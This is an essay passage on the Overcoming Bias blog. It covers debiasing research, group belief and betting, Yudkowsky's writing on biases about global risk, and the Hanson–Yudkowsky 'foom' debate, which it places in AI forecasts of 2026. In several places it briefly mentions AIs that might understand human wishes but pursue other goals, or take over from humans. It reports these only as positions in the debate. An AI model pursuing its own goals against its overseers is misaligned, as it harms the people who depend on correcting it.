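Korteling and colleagues looked for studies that had tested people at least two weeks after training and found only 12. Eleven used games or videos, and most covered the same few biases. The improvements often lasted for eight to twelve weeks. Games usually worked better than videos, although in one experiment their advantage had disappeared after twelve weeks. In the same experiment, a video taught the definitions of biases better than the games did, so being able to define a bias does not mean that someone will avoid it.

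Bishop and colleagues followed their students for much longer, sending them new questions on the same five rules sixteen months after the course ended. The trained students still did better on four of the rules, by 0.83 to 1.06 standard deviations. However, only 28 of the 113 trained students replied. The questions also had the same format as before and came from the same researchers, which may have reminded students of what they had learned. Still, the result is much better than one would expect from most earlier research, and it is hard to square with the claim that debiasing always fades within weeks.

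Evidence that training carries over to new situations is scarcer. Korteling and colleagues found only one study that measured this in a realistic setting where people did not know they were being tested for bias. In that study, Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge had students play a debiasing game and, up to 52 days later, gave them a business case modelled on the *Challenger* launch without telling them it was connected to the game. Trained students were 19% less likely than untrained students to choose the inferior solution that confirmed the initial hypothesis. If 70 in every 100 untrained students chose it, about 57 in every 100 trained students would.

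The reviewers dismiss this result too quickly. In their discussion, they mistakenly treat 19% as the share of students who showed any carry-over, and call it insubstantial. Their better objection is that the students may have learned only to look for disconfirming evidence whenever someone presents them with a hypothesis. Confirmation bias also affects what people read, remember and find convincing when nobody has set them a problem.

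Later research has not settled whether the benefits of training carry over outside the classroom, and Swaryandini and colleagues still list this as an open question. Heerma van Voss and colleagues expect training to bring considerable benefits to national risk analysis, but the field evidence they cite is Sellier's study, which two of them co-wrote. The analysts in their own study improved as much on questions about terrorism and floods as on other questions, which is encouraging, but nobody checked whether the analysts' actual risk assessments became more accurate.

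None of these studies tested whether people become fairer to arguments against their own convictions, which is what the norm most depends on. A direct test would repeat Taber and Lodge's experiment with two groups of people with strong political views, one trained and one untrained. Until someone does this, the evidence supports a modest version of Hanson's premise. People can learn specific rules of reasoning and keep them for a year or more if they practise enough, but it is much less certain that they will apply those rules when they don't want to.

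### Groups and outside checks

The training studies mostly treat bias as a problem for each person separately, but people also form beliefs in groups. In *The Evil Pleasure* (November 2008), Hanson discussed an article in *Nature* by the anthropologist Pascal Boyer, who argued that people show loyalty to a religious group by accepting claims that outsiders find ridiculous. Hanson thought that everyone feels a deep pleasure in sharing with friends a belief that most people reject, and a deeper one in letting others know. "This feeling is EVIL," he wrote, and told readers to look for it in themselves. He accepted that evidence can force someone to disagree with the majority, and that friends may have seen the same evidence, but he objected to enjoying the disagreement. He later added that the contrast between insiders and outsiders mattered more than the size of the group.

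Caplan replied in an Econlib post, *In Defense of Rationalist Clubs* (2008). He asked why Hanson, if he was right, was holding Overcoming Bias meetups around the world, where people surely enjoyed their shared quest and looked down on those who embraced bias. Caplan thought social pressure can fight bias as easily as it encourages it. The economists who had lunch together at George Mason had a norm of "bet or change your mind", and thought less of anyone who broke it. He admitted that some clubs betray their principles, as he had seen in 1989 when he watched the last stages of the Ayn Rand Institute's purge of the philosopher David Kelley.

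Caplan gave no evidence that the lunch norm produced better thinking, but he did identify a real difference between groups. Members can take pride in a rule, such as betting on their claims, without favouring any particular conclusion. But if they share the belief that outsiders are more biased than they are, they have a bias story about everyone else, and Hanson's warning fully applies to them.

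Patri Friedman, another critic, argued that people who enjoy holding a secret truth are useful because they develop unpopular ideas and counteract groupthink. Hanson answered in *What Belief Conformity?* that people can explore different ideas without believing different things. He also doubted that there was any general pressure to agree with the majority. He had reviewed 16 papers on experiments in which people take turns choosing between options, after seeing a private clue and earlier participants' choices. Unless the experimenters paid them to match, people followed others no more than the information in those choices justified. If anything, they relied too much on their own clues and preferred less popular options. Hanson thought conformity was clearest in religion and politics, where a group's identity depends on beliefs that are hard to verify.

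Unlike self-scrutiny, bets penalise biases that people have not noticed. The experts in Yudkowsky's example are 99% confident but right 70% of the time. An expert who trusted that confidence would think it fair to risk $99 to win $1. In ten such bets he would typically win $7 and lose $297, an average loss of $29 a bet. In a prediction market, anyone who spots an error in the price can profit by trading against it. The price may then be accurate even if most traders are as biased as before.

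A market can therefore improve a group's forecast without improving anyone's thinking. Someone who loses a bet may learn from it or may blame bad luck. Others may decline to bet unless they face the social pressure Caplan describes. A bet also needs a precise claim, a date by which the answer will be known, and someone willing to take the other side. Many beliefs about religion and politics meet none of these conditions, so people still have to test those beliefs by examining their own reasoning and listening to critics who disagree with them.

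## How the blog shaped the rationalist community and the debate on AI risk

Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so people who want to judge that risk have to reason about it. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) argued that known biases would distort their reasoning. The draft is dated 31 August, almost three months before Overcoming Bias opened, and it became a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković.

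### Why people might misjudge extinction

Yudkowsky's chapter describes a bias that comes from availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. It makes plane crashes seem more common than they are. In a study the chapter cites, people thought accidents killed as many people as disease, although disease kills about 16 times as many. Their errors closely matched newspapers' selective reporting of deaths.

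Availability can also make people underestimate disasters. People who live on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. If a dam then stops the smaller floods, they feel safe and take fewer precautions, so a big flood does enough damage to raise the average yearly damage. Nobody remembers a human extinction, so Yudkowsky suggested that people may underestimate that risk too.

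This extrapolates from floods, and for AI the bias could work in the other direction, because films have given people vivid examples of murderous machines. Yudkowsky complained on the blog in October 2007 that when he brought up advanced AI, people usually answered with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, as if a film were evidence.

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Of 88 students, 89% thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but the extra detail makes the description sound more like Linda. Professional forecasters made a similar mistake. Those asked about the chance that the United States and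 the Soviet Union would break off relations in 1983 and that Russia would invade Poland gave a higher probability than those asked only about the break in relations.

Yudkowsky feared that detailed reassurances would be persuasive for the same reason. Suppose someone says that a dangerous technology is safe because seven safeguards will all work. If each has a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all seven work is 48%. People usually guess higher. They also underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen, which is 52% for seven independent dangers of 10% each. Yudkowsky placed extinction in this second group because humanity could die out in many different ways.

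The fallacy is an equal problem for detailed stories of doom, which also require many things to happen. The chapter also gives evidence that knowing about a bias may not be enough to avoid it. In one experiment, 57% of people who knew that a flood had happened thought a city was negligent for not preventing it, compared with 56% of those whom the researchers had also told to avoid hindsight bias.

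### The Sequences

Yudkowsky's daily posts often built on one another, so he grouped them into series on subjects such as evolution, the misuse of words, and how to change one's mind. Readers called these series the Sequences. After the 2009 split they became LessWrong's founding texts, and newcomers who raised a question that had already been discussed could expect a link to the relevant post. In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published more than 300 of the posts as a book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*.

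The book's introduction, Bensinger's *Biases*, starts with the difference between bias and random error, as the blog had done. AI was a more delicate subject. For its first two months, LessWrong asked users not to discuss advanced AI, so that the topic would not take over the new site. Yudkowsky still hoped the site would help his cause. In March 2009 he wrote of a "not-so-hidden agenda" and said that many causes would benefit from the spread of rationality, because seeing their merits takes slightly more rationality than usual. This comes close to a bias story, since it implies that people who reject such a cause may not be rational enough to understand it. It also changes the order in Hanson's argument that people should examine their biases before choosing a cause.

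Three of the posts that first appeared on Overcoming Bias remain common references in arguments about AI:

- *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) imagines a machine that can bring about any event its user specifies. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body out. The machine has done what he specified, and a safe request would have had to include nearly everything he cares about.
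- *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that leaving out a single human value could ruin the future. A powerful AI that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it for ever.
- *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) is about a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people. If one multiplies the number of victims by the probability that he is telling the truth, the result can justify paying, however unlikely his story is. Hanson suggested in the comments that very few people can hold such power over so many others, so the probability should fall as the number of victims rises.

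Chatbots now understand what the man with the burning building wants, so the story is weaker as a prediction that machines will take words too literally. It can still illustrate the worry that an AI may understand what people want and pursue something else. Yudkowsky thinks catastrophe is likely, so critics who dismiss AI risk as a Pascal's mugging are not describing his view.

In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) still argue that a superintelligent AI would very probably pursue the wrong goals. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the same case that year in their bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A congressman held up a copy in the chambers of Congress in January 2026, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026).

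### The debate of 2008

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the blog about what would happen when AI became able to improve itself. Both took seriously the idea that machines would one day match people and transform the economy, but they disagreed about whether a single project could improve its AI so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* later collected the posts and a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate in 730 pages.

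Hanson began with UberTool, an imaginary company that asks investors for money, claiming it can use its tools to make better tools until it outgrows everyone else. He compared it with the research group of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In the 1960s, the group tried to use its own computer tools to get better at making them. Others adopted many of the group's ideas, but the group did not take over the computer industry.

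He looked at how growth had changed in the past. By his rough estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 1,000 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Growth therefore sped up by a factor of about 250 in the first change and 67 in the second. Another change of similar size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months.

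That would be extremely fast, but Hanson expected many firms to share in it. Britain industrialised first and gained from it, yet other countries copied its methods. He thought ideas would leak between AI projects too, and that firms would specialise and buy what they needed from each other. In his view, intelligence depends on many pieces of knowledge, so a single project was unlikely to find them all.

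Yudkowsky tried to work out the causes of growth. Evolution had produced human brains without getting any better at designing them. People then used those brains to improve their tools and science, but could not redesign the brains themselves. An AI that did AI research would remove this limit, because each improvement would make it better at finding the next one. He thought this could take "weeks or hours" and leave one AI far ahead of everyone else.

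Engineers whose minds ran on the computer chips they designed would think faster each time they doubled the chips' speed. If the first doubling took two years and every doubling needed the same amount of thought, the second would take one year, the third six months, and so on, so any number of doublings would take less than four years in total. If each doubling needed twice as much thought as the last, every one would take two years and there would be no explosion. Much of the disagreement was about which case is closer to the truth.

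Yudkowsky and Hanson each had a reasonable objection to the other's method. Yudkowsky thought that a few past changes in growth rates were little help in predicting what a machine that rewrites itself would do, since nothing like it had existed. Hanson replied that ideas such as recursive self-improvement had not been validated against past events, whereas economists had tested theirs many times. A writer on Econlib doubted that superintelligence was possible but sided with Hanson if it was, remarking that people learn more about the world from observation than from imagination.

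Hanson and Yudkowsky did not come to agree. In a discussion of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score their predictions, a commenter put Hanson's estimate of AI doom below 1% and Yudkowsky's above 99%. According to Shapira (2024), Hanson's estimate was still below 1% when he debated another believer in AI risk in *Robin Hanson & Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*. The estimates differ partly because the two men define doom differently. If AIs with unfamiliar values gradually took over from humans, Hanson might call them our successors, while Yudkowsky would call it a catastrophe.

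The two people who had done most to promote the norm still had a large disagreement, although both knew the theorem on disagreement. They may have had different prior beliefs, which the theorem does not rule out, but each also had reason to suspect his own judgement.

### How the two views fit late 2026

The best recent evidence about AI self-improvement comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress there 1.7 times as fast.

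Lifland and colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was then less than 4%. After METR's report, all of them expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean, roughly, an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

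The speed-up fits Yudkowsky's central idea, since AI is now helping to make better AI. He was also right about Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand. Hanson had praised Cyc, but today's systems learned mostly from huge amounts of text. If the new forecasts are correct, this feedback will soon become much stronger.

So far, though, AI development has looked more like what Hanson predicted. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes AI as getting "a bit more useful every month for years now". Large companies compete in public and sell their systems while developing them, and no secret project has left the rest behind. Yudkowsky has conceded that AI based on deep learning improved faster and earlier than he had described to Hanson. Lifland and colleagues warn that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman researcher,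 and perhaps the model itself. They mention this as a danger, but it also supports Hanson's claim that ideas leak.

Hanson also made mistakes. He expected copies of human brains to arrive before AI of this kind. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said it was too early to put much effort into AI risk, because people would know more later. That argument holds only while there is time to wait, and the new forecasts suggest there is little left.

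The main question of 2008 remains open because nobody has yet built an AI that can replace the best human researchers. A 1.7-fold improvement at one company is real feedback, but a rival a few months behind may soon get the same benefit. Yudkowsky's scenario could also come from an entirely new method. *Foom and Doom 1* defends this possibility while conceding that very profitable technologies rarely make a leap that people could have made years earlier.

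### What each side says about bias

Hanson has explained the fear of AI as a bias. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he argued that recent progress had triggered our instinctive fear of powerful strangers. He thought this fear was mistaken because future AIs would be our descendants, and evolution does not favour people who fight their own descendants. He returned to the subject on 25 September 2026 in *Don't Other AIs*, which he began by asking the chatbot Grok 4.6 to summarise how humans usually treat outsiders as "others".

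Part of Robin Hanson's argument is factual. People who fear AI often imagine AIs acting together against humanity, but clever people do not unite against everyone else, and AIs may not either. He also explains the whole disagreement by saying that "some of us 'other' the AIs more", which is the kind of appeal to bias he warned about in 2007. He may be right about where the fear comes from, but people can fear something instinctively and also have good reason to fear it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes the remark in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024). He agrees that the worry involves fear of an uncontrolled other, but asks whether such fear is always a vice.

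*Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, an essay by a former neuroscientist who now works on AI alignment, discusses possible bias on both sides of the AI risk debate. Some people may want to believe in a bright future, and others may be proud of facing doom bravely. Psychologists have found that experts develop reliable intuitions when they get plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback, but forecasters of superhuman AI get very little such practice.

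The essay gives an example of how the choice of method can affect the answer. Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for an AI catastrophe and put the risk at about 5%, later 10%. Soares listed three conditions that must all hold for things to go well and put the risk above 90%. Moderate probabilities for each step can produce estimates this far apart. Someone who gives each of Carlsmith's six steps a 60% chance gets a risk of 5%, while someone who gives each of Soares's three conditions a 40% chance gets 94%. Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter describes this problem of combined probabilities, which here can push people's estimates in either direction.

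The essay then estimates how large the combined effect of several modest biases could be. Each factor below multiplies the odds a person gives to a favoured belief, so a factor of 2 would turn even odds into two to one.

| Source of bias | Very careful thinker (all guesses) | Typical thinker | Basis for the typical figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | 1.05 | 1.25 | Guess |
| Selecting evidence | 1.1 | 1.9 | Experiments |
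| Evaluating evidence | 1.06 | 1.12 | Experiments |
| Remembering evidence | 1.02 | 1.1 | A few experiments |
| Other people's framing | 1.05 | 1.25 | Guess |
| Other people's selection | 1.1 | 2 | Guess |
| Other people's evaluation | 1.06 | 1.12 | Guess informed by a few studies |
| Other people's memory | 1.02 | 1.1 | Guess |

For a typical thinker, the factors multiply to 9.0. The essayist reduces this to 6.6 because the biases do not always push in the same direction, but the size of the reduction is another guess. The typical thinker then has 86% confidence in a belief that deserves 50%. A very careful thinker has 58%, someone who is careful only about selecting evidence has 69%, and a highly motivated person in an echo chamber has 97%.

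These numbers are much less certain than they look. The three factors based most directly on experiments multiply to 2.3, which would raise 50% to 70% before any reduction. Even that assumes that people who pick twice as many articles on their own side double their odds, when they might allow for their one-sided reading. The total is less convincing than the general point that small biases can compound when each step of an argument depends on the last and nothing corrects the result. The essayist suggests that people state their own view separately from the view they reach after considering other people's, so that a community does not count the same opinion many times.

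Outsiders have made broader criticisms. In *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'* (Talking Points Memo, September 2026), the journalist Josh Marshall called the popular versions of rationalism and two related movements a mix of "absurd and nonsensical ideas". It gave him pause that so many people who fear AI came from that world, but he added that the absurdity of these ideas does not mean AI is fine.

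The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow until it becomes omniscience. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Scott Alexander, a blogger who had written for LessWrong in its early years, replied on behalf of the rationalists in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that newer models had become better at many different tasks at once. He also listed occasions since 2019 when Pinker doubted that AI would improve much and it then did.

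This record is a good reason to distrust Pinker's doubts about further progress, but it does not show that more capable AI would be dangerous. Alexander also announced that after answering the arguments he would move on to "directly impugning your honor". Pinker continued the exchange on 23 November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), which distinguished AI safety from AI doom.
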